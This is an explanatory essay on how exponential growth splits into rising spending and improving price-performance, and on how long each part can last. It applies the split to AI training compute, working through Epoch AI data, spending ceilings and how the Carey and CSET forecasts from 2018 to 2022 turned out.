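# Spending-driven and efficiency-driven exponential trends, and how long each lasts

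## Two ways a quantity can grow exponentially

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Railway mileage, the number of working scientists and the computing used to train an AI model have all grown this way for long periods. When people have to pay for the quantity, it can grow because they spend more money each year or because each dollar buys more than it used to. How much each contributes cannot be determined from the quantity alone, but it affects how long the growth is likely to last, because budgets usually reach their limits well before technical improvement does.

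Two hypothetical agencies operate in a country whose economy produces $30 trillion a year, about as much as the United States. This year, a weather bureau spends $1 billion on a thousand computers at $1 million each, and a roads department spends $1 billion on a thousand kilometers of road at $1 million per kilometer. After that, the amount each agency buys doubles every year. The bureau's budget stays at $1 billion because the price of a computer halves every year. The price of a kilometer of road doesn't change, so the legislature doubles the department's budget every year.

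| Year | Computers or kilometers bought that year | Price of one computer | Weather bureau's budget | Roads department's budget | Roads budget as a share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $1 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | 0.003% |
| 5 | 32,000 | $31,250 | $1 billion | $32 billion | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.02 million | $977 | $1 billion | $1.02 trillion | 3.4% |
| 15 | 32.8 million | $31 | $1 billion | $32.8 trillion | 109% |

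On a logarithmic chart, where every doubling takes up the same height, both agencies' purchases lie on the same straight line. But just before year 15, the roads department would need to spend the economy's entire output. Economic growth of 2 percent a year would delay this by about five months. The weather bureau could continue into year 16 for the same $1 billion if someone had found a way to sell the $31 computer for about $15. The price will eventually stop halving, but the bureau's accounts can't be used to predict when.

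A straight line on a logarithmic scale is the usual sign of exponential growth. *The Big Crunch* (Goodstein, 1994) reproduces a famous example, a chart by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price in which the cumulative number of scientific journals rises about tenfold every 50 years. The steepness of such a line is easiest to grasp as a doubling time. A quantity that multiplies by a factor *g* each year doubles every ln 2 / ln *g* years. Growth of 41 percent a year means doubling every two years, and fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months. The number of journals in Price's chart doubled about every 15 years.

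### The identity

What separates the two agencies is price-performance: how much of a good one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. For computers the usual measure is operations per second per dollar. It rises when a manufacturer charges less for the same chip and also when a chip at the same price does more, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains, and designing chips for one kind of work can raise it further. The amount bought in a year is then

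quantity = spending × price-performance.

Both terms need the same inflation-adjusted dollars. Otherwise a general rise in prices shows up as growth in the quantity.

Spending splits once more. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and the share of output is annual spending on something divided by GDP, either a nation's or the world's. So

quantity = share of output × output × price-performance.

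Because the terms multiply, their growth factors multiply too. A buyer who spends 40 percent more, on goods of which each dollar buys 40 percent more, ends up with 96 percent more (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96), where adding the percentages would suggest 80. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the product into a sum:

doublings per year of the quantity = doublings per year of the share + doublings per year of output + doublings per year of price-performance.

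Doublings per year can be added directly, but doubling times first have to be converted to doublings per year by taking their reciprocals.

The identity holds by arithmetic whatever the causes, but its terms can affect each other. A rush of buyers can bid up the price of a scarce good, so that extra spending lowers price-performance for a while. *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found that excess demand had pushed graphics chips to two or three times their retail price, and warned that the cost of computation might rise as a result. Conversely, a seller with a large profit margin can raise price-performance without any technical advance by giving up that margin, but only once.

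### Training compute as a worked case

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) Training runs a great many examples through the model and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its answers. In 2018, OpenAI published influential estimates of models' training compute. Where it could, it multiplied the operations per example by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. For models whose developers had published too little for this, it multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, the running time and an assumed fraction of the rated speed that chips reach in practice. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. On a trend that quadruples every year, even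 a threefold error shifts a point by less than ten months.

People track the compute used to train a single model partly because it can be measured. OpenAI named better algorithms, more data and more compute as the drivers of AI progress, and found only compute easy to quantify. It chose the compute used for a single model, rather than the capacity of the largest data center, as the figure most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Experience since then has mostly justified the interest in compute. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, training with more compute, power and data has consistently improved performance. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and models the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete as growing in proportion to the growth of a developer's research compute, including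 compute for experiments. In that model, slower compute growth means slower progress. The evidence for the model is weaker than its conclusion, because two quantities that both rose steadily over the same years would look much the same if a third factor had driven them both.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown roughly fourfold a year since 2010, mostly through higher spending. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek shows how to calculate the spending growth behind such a rate. Fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 16 in two years. Korinek assumes that chips become twice as efficient in that time, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Spending must then grow by a factor of 8, which is almost a tripling every year. Compute therefore doubles twice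 a year, with spending contributing 1.5 doublings and efficiency 0.5, so spending accounts for three quarters of the growth. Korinek's efficiency figure comes from a rule of thumb, and measured rates shift the proportions somewhat.

### Why the two parts have different lifetimes

A share of output cannot pass 100 percent. Price applied this limit to science in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He observed that the number of scientists had risen by five orders of magnitude and could not rise by another two, or there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*). Society would also be spending twice as much money on them as it had. Research then took about 2 percent of gross national product, according to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, so a hundredfold increase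 would take 200 percent.

The economy limits only what people spend. Ekers (2009), in *Big and Small*, compares several fast trends with economic growth. Overseas telephone calls doubled every 5 years and the number of internet hosts every year, while gross national product took 20 years to double. He concludes that such growth cannot go on indefinitely. This is right for spending, but calls and hosts are quantities, and a quantity can outgrow the economy for a very long time if its price keeps falling, as with the weather bureau's computers.

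In practice, spending stops far short of 100 percent. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost only about 0.4 percent of US GDP at its peak, and NASA's budget during the Apollo program peaked at about 0.8 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get*. If the invented roads department's limit were 0.8 percent, it would reach that limit in about eight years instead of fifteen, because a ceiling 125 times lower removes only seven doublings.

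The ceiling also depends on who pays. Ekers, a radio astronomer, describes how his field kept growing by moving from instruments that one researcher could afford to instruments funded by institutes, then to national and finally international facilities. Each move raised the limit on resources, but a field can't make such moves indefinitely. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) considered the same problem for AI, assuming that a government could spend more than a technology company. Carey found that the trend at the time could last much beyond a decade only if the economy began to grow at a comparable rate.

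Price-performance can improve without buyers spending more, so their budgets don't limit it. In 2018, OpenAI expected cost to limit the number of chips used and physics to limit the efficiency of each chip. But efficiency gains also depend on research, which gets harder. *Infinite Growth* (2022) summarizes the best-known study of this, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that keeping up Moore's law had come to require 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Across the whole economy, the study found, research effort has to double about every 13 years to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *Below the Surface* (2026) argues that physical limits and rising research costs affect chips at the same time and are hard to tell apart.

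So efficiency-driven growth also depends on rising spending, in this case on research, which the makers of the good pay for directly and its buyers only indirectly. It can continue for a time because this spending grows slowly. Research that costs $1 billion a year and doubles in cost every 13 years would take about 190 years to reach $30 trillion, compared with 15 years for the roads department. Still, the two parts are not fully separate, because chip companies pay for research out of sales, and if sales stop growing, the research budget may too.

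Falling prices also cannot sustain a trend that depends heavily on spending. CSET's report extrapolated the rapid growth in training compute between 2012 and 2018 to estimate when a single model would cost as much as annual US GDP. The date was June 2026 if the price of computation stayed constant, November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and May 2027 if it doubled every two years. The projection showed how absurd the trend would become if it continued, more than it forecast actual costs, and no model has come close to costing that much. Growth slowed instead, and CSET, which already saw signs of this in 2022, expected a slowdown rather than an abrupt end.

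### What it means for a trend to end

Slowing is the mildest way for a trend to end. Spending stops rising but price-performance keeps improving, so the quantity still grows exponentially at a lower rate, which appears on a logarithmic chart as a straight line with a shallower slope. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) describes this outcome for AI if funding levels off. With Korinek's round numbers, growth would drop from two doublings a year to half a doubling, and a sixteenfold increase would take eight years instead of two. If spending stayed a constant share of output and the economy grew 2 percent a year, the rise in spending would add only about 0.03 doublings a year.

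The level can also stay flat when neither spending nor price-performance is improving, as with the roads department once the legislature freezes its budget. The department would go on building the same number of kilometers each year, so annual construction would be flat while the country's total road length still grew, by a smaller percentage every year. A chart of annual construction would show that the boom had ended, but somebody looking only at total length might not notice for years.

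Funders can also cut spending, even when no ceiling is near. Annual purchases then drop immediately, but the accumulated stock shrinks only if items wear out faster than buyers replace them. Carey treats his dates as upper bounds because growth in AI experiments could stop earlier, suddenly or gradually, if the research proved less useful than its backers hoped.

A trend can also appear to end and then resume. Price thought that a field of science that hits a ceiling may become chaotic or die out, but may also reorganize around a new technology and begin another period of exponential growth. Ekers gives particle accelerators as the standard example. From 1930 on, each type of machine raised the attainable energy exponentially until it reached its limit and physicists turned to another type. Over 60 years, the record energy rose about ten-billion-fold, though a physicist who followed only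 one type of machine would have seen the trend end. The energy curve alone doesn't show how much of the combined rise came from better designs and how much from larger budgets.

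## Splitting AI compute growth into money and price-performance

Splitting the growth of training compute requires estimates of how much developers spend and how much compute a dollar buys. According to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90 percent confidence interval 4× to 6×), training costs are growing 3.5× a year, and AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Frontier models here are those that were among the five largest by compute when they were released.

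Fivefold growth is about 2.3 doublings a year. Rising cost accounts for 1.8 of these and price-performance for 0.6. The sum is slightly more than the total, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, but trends fitted separately over different years rarely match exactly, and 5.2 is well inside the interval. Spending therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth in training compute. Its share is 75 percent if we count all growth not due to price-performance, and 78 percent if we divide the cost doublings by the total.

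Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's cost estimates, describes them as amortized hardware plus energy. Amortizing means charging a training run only for the part of the chips' working life that it uses. If a $1 billion cluster lasts four years and a run occupies it for three months, the run's hardware cost is about $62 million. A run twice as long costs twice as much and does twice as much computing, so compute per dollar stays the same and the extra time counts as spending. Estimates of this kind start from the chips and their prices, so the three growth rates fit together well partly because of how the costs are calculated.

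Epoch AI calculates price-performance from chip sales. For each quarter from early 2023 to late 2025, it adds up the rated performance of all the AI chips sold and divides by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of each chip type × units sold) / Σ (price of each chip type × units sold)

Nvidia's chips dominate the result because buyers spent the most on them in those years. An exponential trend through the 12 quarters rises 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Comparing two Nvidia chips released nine years apart gives the same annual rate. The GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar.

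### What fourfold growth requires

Fivefold growth is the high end of the 4× to 5× a year that Epoch AI recommended in 2024, both as a summary of the recent trend and as a baseline for the future. At 4×, compute doubles twice a year. Improving price-performance supplies 0.58 of those two doublings, and increased spending supplies the other 1.42, or 71 percent. Real spending on training then has to grow about 2.7× a year (4 / 1.49). Korinek's rule of thumb implied 2.8×, so using a measured rate of price-performance improvement instead changes the result little.

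At 2.7× a year, a training budget of $1 billion becomes about $140 billion in five years. Chip purchases across the whole industry have grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that capital expenditure by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, is growing about 70 percent a year. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than that for now because they are taking a rising share of the world's AI chips, up from a combined 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025. Once that share stops rising, fourfold annual growth in their compute would, by the newsletter's estimate, require total capital expenditure to more than double every year, even after chip improvements.

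### Longer training runs

Developers have also obtained more compute by keeping the same chips running for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, which is nearly half a doubling. In a separate breakdown of training compute since 2018, Epoch AI estimates annual growth of 1.69× in the number of chips, 1.53× in training time and 1.41× in the speed of each chip. On a logarithmic scale, that gives longer runs about a third of the total. (The fraction of their rated speed that chips reach in practice may also be rising, by about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models have estimates.)

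This breakdown is physical and doesn't separate money from price-performance. A faster chip usually costs more, so part of the 1.41× comes from higher spending.

Training time can't keep growing for long. Chips and training methods improve during a run, so a developer that commits to a very long run misses improvements that a competitor starting later can use. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that on current trends frontier training runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

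The effect on budgets depends on how a developer pays. A company that rents its chips pays for every additional month, but one that owns them has already paid, and gives up only the other uses it could have made of them. For the owner, the identity has three terms:

training compute = hardware spending × chip performance per dollar × training time

With training time growing 1.4× a year and price-performance 1.49×, hardware spending needs to grow only 1.9× a year for compute to grow fourfold. When training time stops growing, spending must grow 2.7× a year instead. Developers that want to stay on the trend after 2027 would then have to increase their chip purchases faster than before.

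### Why estimates of cost growth differ

Published estimates of cost growth range from 1.9× to 3.5× a year, partly because they measure different costs. The lowest comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Among systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up, performance grew 2.5× a year and the cost of buying the hardware grew 1.9×. The leading system in 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. The leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost an estimated $7 billion.

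The middle figure, 2.4× a year since 2016, comes from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). It is based on amortized cost, so it includes the effect of longer training runs. Pilz and colleagues attribute the gap between 1.9× and 2.4× to longer runs and rising staff costs. Staff costs probably don't contribute, since Cottier and colleagues describe the 2.4× as growth in hardware and energy costs for the final training run. Longer runs are enough to explain the gap, because multiplying 1.9 by 1.4 for the longer runs gives about 2.7, which is within the 2.4× estimate's 90 percent interval of 2.0× to 2.9×.

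The supercomputer data can also be used to check the overall split. For systems owned by companies, which carry out nearly all large training runs, hardware cost grew 2.05× a year and performance per dollar grew 1.47×, measured in each chip's fastest number format. Training time grew 1.4× a year. Multiplying the three rates gives 4.2× a year, in line with the growth of training compute over those years. Hardware spending accounts for 50 percent of this growth, price-performance for 27 percent and longer runs for 23 percent. If longer runs count as spending, as they do in amortized costs, spending's share is 73 percent.

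The difference between 2.4× and 3.5× is harder to explain. The older series starts in 2016 and covers frontier models generally, whereas the dashboard's fivefold compute trend is for language models since 2020, whose compute has grown faster. The older figures are also inconsistent. A 2.4× annual rise in cost, combined with the 1.35× price-performance growth that Epoch AI used before its sales-based estimate, would produce compute growth of only 3.2× a year, well short of 4× to 5×. Either costs rose faster than 2.4× a year or price-performance improved faster than 1.35×.

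Developers' total compute bills fit the higher rate better. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These bills include the cost of experiments and of serving users, so they could grow at a different rate from the cost of a single training run.

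### What can distort the split

An error that stays the same percentage from year to year doesn't affect a growth rate. Pilz and colleagues expect a typical cost estimate to be within a factor of three of the true cost. They estimate the price of a whole system by adding the same percentage markups to the chip price for every machine. If those markups were all 20 percent too high, costs would still have grown 1.9× a year. Only errors that change over time distort the split between spending and price-performance, and several errors in these estimates probably do change over time.

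Some of the growth in price-performance comes from the number formats that chips use. A chip can perform roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, because 8-bit numbers have fewer digits. AI developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training in the late 2010s and have been moving to 8-bit since. Pilz and colleagues find that performance per dollar grew 1.36× a year at a fixed 16 bits, and 1.51× a year when they count the fastest format each system supports, so lower precision added about 0.15 doublings a year. Over a longer period, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, support for such formats raised price-performance up to tenfold.

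Epoch AI's 1.49× excludes most of this gain because it is based on a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. But Epoch's estimates of training compute count every operation equally, whatever the format. A switch to 8-bit training therefore raises measured compute without raising measured price-performance, so subtracting price-performance growth from compute growth counts the difference as money. Adding 0.15 doublings to price-performance would reduce money's share of fivefold growth from 75 to 69 percent. It would also make efficiency gains look more durable than they are, since an 8-bit format can be halved only three times before it reaches one bit.

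Chip makers' margins affect measured price-performance because Epoch AI records the price the final customer pays, which for Nvidia's chips includes a large profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so Epoch AI uses the lower price they pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. If buyers had moved a tenth of their spending in late 2025 from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, average price-performance would have risen about 15 percent without any technical progress. Such a shift may be under way, as Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the Google chips shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

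Memory has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-bandwidth memory makes up 63 percent of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024. If the other components cost the same as before, the memory in an average chip now costs 57 percent more and the components as a whole about 30 percent more. Some of that money may buy more memory, which makes a chip more useful, but a measure based on operations per second reflects only the higher price. Epoch AI also uses a single price for most chips throughout their sales life, so its series wouldn't show price increases after launch for those chips.

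The 1.49× is also an average of two very different periods. Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when Nvidia's H100 dominated sales, and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. If compute grew fivefold a year throughout, price-performance contributed 4 percent of the growth in the first period and 43 percent in the second. Comparing only the first and last quarters, instead of fitting a trend, gives about 40 percent a year rather than 49. The series ends before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, for which the company had recorded no sales by July 2026, according to Epoch AI. A year or two of data from either side of a switch between generations is a poor guide to the underlying rate.

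Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing capacity, but the price-performance series uses purchase prices. Rents can rise faster than purchase prices when capacity is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, whereas the purchase price it uses for the H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. At the higher rent, a developer that tripled its spending would get only 2.3 times as many hours on the same chips. For Anthropic and OpenAI, spending may therefore account for a larger share of recent compute growth than purchase prices suggest.

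The compute trend since early 2025 is the weakest part of the data, because developers of closed models rarely disclose enough to estimate their training compute. In the dataset behind Epoch AI's long-run trend, the latest Anthropic model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the latest closed OpenAI model is GPT-4.5, both from February 2025. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would imply a run about nine times as large by November 2026. A run of that size may well have taken place, but the trend line only assumes it. In Poleg's chart, the cost of the most expensive known run has risen only about tenfold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and mid-2026. That is about a doubling every year, far below 3.5×, and missing models are a more likely reason than a sudden slowdown in spending growth.

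OpenAI's total capacity is easier to track because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers. From those figures, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Capacity has grown about fourfold a year, while compute spending grows threefold, which would make money's share of the growth 79 percent. The comparison is rough because the spending trend runs into 2026, but it doesn't rely on estimates for individual models.

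### The split with slower price-performance

Many analyses use a lower rate of chip improvement than 1.49×. When Epoch AI itself forecast total compute in May 2026, it assumed that AI chips would keep becoming about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. The table shows both rates.

| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in price-performance per year | Doublings per year from price-performance | Doublings per year from money | Money's share of growth | Required growth in real spending per year |
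|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.49× | 0.58 | 1.75 | 75% | 3.4× |
| 5× | 1.3× | 0.38 | 1.94 | 84% | 3.8× |
| 4× | 1.49× | 0.58 | 1.42 | 71% | 2.7× |
| 4× | 1.3× | 0.38 | 1.62 | 81% | 3.1× |

Lowering annual price-performance growth from 1.49× to 1.3× cuts efficiency's contribution by a third but raises money's share by only about ten percentage points, because that share was already large. The change affects required spending more because the difference compounds. If compute grows fourfold a year for five years, the budget must rise about 280-fold at the lower rate, twice as much as at the higher one. Money's share is smallest, at 63 percent, when compute grows fourfold a year and price-performance grows 1.66×, the top of its interval.

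## Counting the doublings left before a spending ceiling

Increased spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth in training compute, so compute can keep growing at its current rate only while spending keeps doubling. How long that can last depends on how many more times spending can double and how long each doubling takes.

Suppose annual spending on something takes up a share *s* of output and can't rise beyond a share *c*, the spending ceiling. If spending doubles *a* times a year and output doubles *b* times a year, the share doubles *a* − *b* times a year. After *t* years it has grown from *s* to *s* multiplied by 2 to the power (*a* − *b*)*t*. Setting this equal to *c* and solving for *t* gives

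years left = log₂(ceiling share ÷ present share) ÷ (doublings per year of spending − doublings per year of output)

For example, to go from 0.1 percent of output to a ceiling of 3 percent, spending's share must rise thirtyfold, which is 4.9 doublings. Spending that grows 2.7× a year doubles 1.43 times a year, and an economy that grows 2 percent a year doubles 0.03 times. The share therefore doubles 1.40 times a year and reaches the ceiling in 3.5 years.

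The table shows the years left in other cases, again assuming output grows 2 percent a year. The 2× column is close to the growth in the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers, and the 2.7× column is close to the spending growth needed for fourfold compute growth.

| Present share of output | Ceiling | Spending grows 1.5× a year | Spending grows 2× a year | Spending grows 2.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
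| 0.1% | 1% | 6.0 years | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.1% | 3% | 8.8 years | 5.1 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 11.9 years | 6.8 years | 4.7 years |
| 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 3% | 2.8 years | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 1% | 10% | 6.0 years | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Time added by doubling the ceiling | | 22 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |

The ceiling is the hardest number to know, but it affects the answer least. At 2.7× a year, doubling it adds less than nine months. Two people who disagree about whether the limit is 3 or 10 percent of output differ by only 15 months about when spending would get there. An error in the present share has the same small effect, because only the ratio of the two shares counts. (The 15 months matter more once spending is close to the limit. From a starting share of 1 percent, they more than double the time left.)

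The growth rate matters much more than the ceiling. Slowing spending growth from 2.7× to 1.5× a year multiplies every entry by 2.5. Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew 2.4× a year, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. Across that interval, spending would take 2.1 to 3.4 years to rise from 0.1 to 1 percent of output. That spread is about as large as the time that tripling the ceiling would add.

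Economic growth hardly affects the time left while spending grows this fast. If output grew 5 percent a year instead of 2, the 3.5 years in the example would lengthen by less than six weeks. But as spending growth slows toward the economy's growth rate, the denominator approaches zero and the time left grows without limit.

### The tenfold trend of 2018

Several people made this kind of count after OpenAI published *AI and Compute* in 2018. *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. OpenAI put the doubling time at 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Custom chips explained part of this growth, but OpenAI thought the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Until 2014,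 most leading results used one to eight graphics chips.

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, noted in written testimony for a 2018 congressional hearing (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*) that Moore's law, doubling every 18 months, would have produced only a 12-fold increase over the period when the actual increase was 300,000-fold. A 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings and a 12-fold increase is 3.6, so by this rough comparison, about 80 percent of the doublings had to come from something other than the usual progress in chips.

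OpenAI thought the trend could continue for "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough. Companies were using most of their neural-network computing to run models rather than train them, so they could reassign chips to training or afford to buy many more. The largest runs used hardware that had cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so OpenAI concluded that absolute limits were far away.

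$5 million and $1 trillion are only 17.6 doublings apart, which would take five years at 3.4 months each. If price-performance had doubled every two years, the trend could have lasted ten months longer. OpenAI's forecast was therefore barely possible. To stay on the trend for "several more years", developers would have had to go through most of the doublings between $5 million and the world's entire hardware budget.

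### Carey's count

In July 2018, Carey used OpenAI's figure at the time, a compute doubling time of 3.5 months, which is 3.43 doublings a year. Carey assumed that the price of computing would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, which offsets between 0.83 and 0.28 of those doublings. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore double 2.60 to 3.15 times a year.

The starting point was a rough cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's chief executive said the hardware cost up to $35 million, but other projects used it too. At public cloud prices, the final training run alone would have cost $35 million, though Carey guessed that Google's internal costs were about a tenth of that. A threefold error in the $10 million estimate would move the result by only six or seven months.

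Carey then chose two limits on spending for a single experiment. A large technology company might spend $20 billion, about as much as Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, based on its peak spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Carey also considered specialized hardware that would make computing 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the normal fall in prices.

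| Limit | Doublings from $10 million | Years left if prices fall tenfold in 12 years | Years left if prices fall tenfold in 4 years | Years left as Carey calculated them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (company) | 11.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.7–4.6 |
| $200 billion (government) | 14.3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.9–6.0 |
| $200 billion, with hardware 1,000 times cheaper | 24.3 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 8.2–10.2 |

Carey summarized the result as 3.5 to 10 years. The published times are 7 to 9 percent too long because of an error in a footnote. Carey correctly calculated that compute grew tenfold every 0.97 years, but then used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, which should have been 1.03. The error has little effect because both numbers are close to one.

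The size of the limit made little difference to the dates in the table. The government's limit was ten times a company's, but that added only about a year. The $20 billion limit for companies now looks too low, since Anthropic spends nearly half that on computing in a quarter, though not on a single experiment. Raising the limit to $200 billion would have made Carey's date for companies only 13 to 15 months later.

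Carey thought it bold of Brockman to tell Congress that the trend would continue for another five years. On Carey's figures, no company could have afforded to keep up by then, and the government could have done so for only about another year. Brockman's written testimony included a weaker prediction, that existing technology would allow "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years. That prediction came true, although the trend did not last.

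*On AI and Compute*, a reply to Carey from March 2019, pointed out that AlphaGo Zero was already well over a year old. If the trend had continued since then, companies the size of Google and Amazon had about 2.5 years left from the date of the post. The post treated even this as an upper bound, because firms might not want AI to displace their other research. It added that nobody had good data on recent projects, so the trend might already have ended.

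### Lohn and Musser's count

CSET's 2022 report, by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, extended the same trend until the cost of the largest model reached US GDP. It measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second, and it cost about $450 on Google's cloud. According to the trend line, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days, at a cost of more than $450 million.

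GDP was then about $23 trillion, 15.6 doublings above the cost. With a 3.4-month doubling time, constant prices and CSET's assumption of 3 percent economic growth, the gap would shrink by 3.49 doublings a year. The cost would therefore equal GDP after 15.6 / 3.49 = 4.5 years, which matches CSET's date of June 2026.

Before reaching GDP, the projected cost of a single model passed the $3.5 billion cost of the National Ignition Facility, a US laser-fusion laboratory, in October 2022, and the $13.25 billion cost of finding the Higgs boson in May 2023. CSET considered even the Higgs figure improbable for a single model, so it expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already.

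CSET also calculated a separate limit from the supply of chips, estimating that data centers received about 35 million AI chips a year. By December 2025, a model on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every data center for three years. Ten times as many chips would move the date only to December 2026. The chip limit and the spending limit gave dates within months of each other because, at a doubling time of 3.4 months, growth reaches even a much higher limit soon after a lower one.

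CSET started its count from the cost of a hypothetical model on the trend line rather than the cost of the largest existing model. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, cost between $1.65 million and $4.6 million to train by CSET's estimates, while a model on the trend line would have cost $9.4 million. By late 2021, Nvidia and its partners had estimated the compute needed for a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers). Such a model would have cost at least $19 million and been a year behind the trend. CSET took both cases as signs that growth might already be slowing.

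### How the forecasts turned out

The tenfold trend broke earlier than any of these counts required. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Returning to the trend would have taken a model with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

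The evidence for a break was thin at first because it depended on the training compute of one program, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing AlphaStar. An earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have roughly fit the trend. Lyzhov's estimate was less than a tenth of that, and a reader corrected it to 6 × 10²² FLOP, one fortieth of the earlier figure. Later models settled the question. The table compares three of them with CSET's trend line and with an extrapolation from GPT-3 at the 4× to 5× a year that Epoch AI recommended in May 2024.

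| Model | Date | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | The 3.4-month trend | Growth of 4× to 5× a year from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁴ | starting point |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1–3 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁹ | 0.4–1.1 × 10²⁷ |

GPT-3 fell below the old trend line by a factor of about 6, GPT-4 by about 80 and Grok 4 by about 900. Grok 4 still used more than 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, or growth of 4.3× a year. That is within the slower range Epoch AI recommended, and it is a fair test because Epoch AI made the recommendation 14 months before Grok 4 came out.

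OpenAI's cautious forecast was right that compute would keep growing quickly but wrong about the trend. Carey's upper bounds held easily. Carey's bound for companies was early 2022, when the trend would have required a $20 billion experiment. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million, about 11 doublings below that limit. No developer had come close to exhausting its budget, so the spending ceiling can't have broken the trend.

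The cause of the break is uncertain. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that the tenfold rate came partly from drawing one line through two groups of models. They collected 123 notable systems, whereas OpenAI had fitted its trend to 15. Compute for ordinary models had doubled about every six months since 2010. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began training models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, and compute for these large models then doubled only about every ten months. A line from the small models of 2012 to the giant ones of 2017 therefore includes a one-time jump in budgets that nobody could repeat every year. Sevilla and colleagues say they aren't confident in the division, and with only 16 to 19 large models, the slower growth could be noise.

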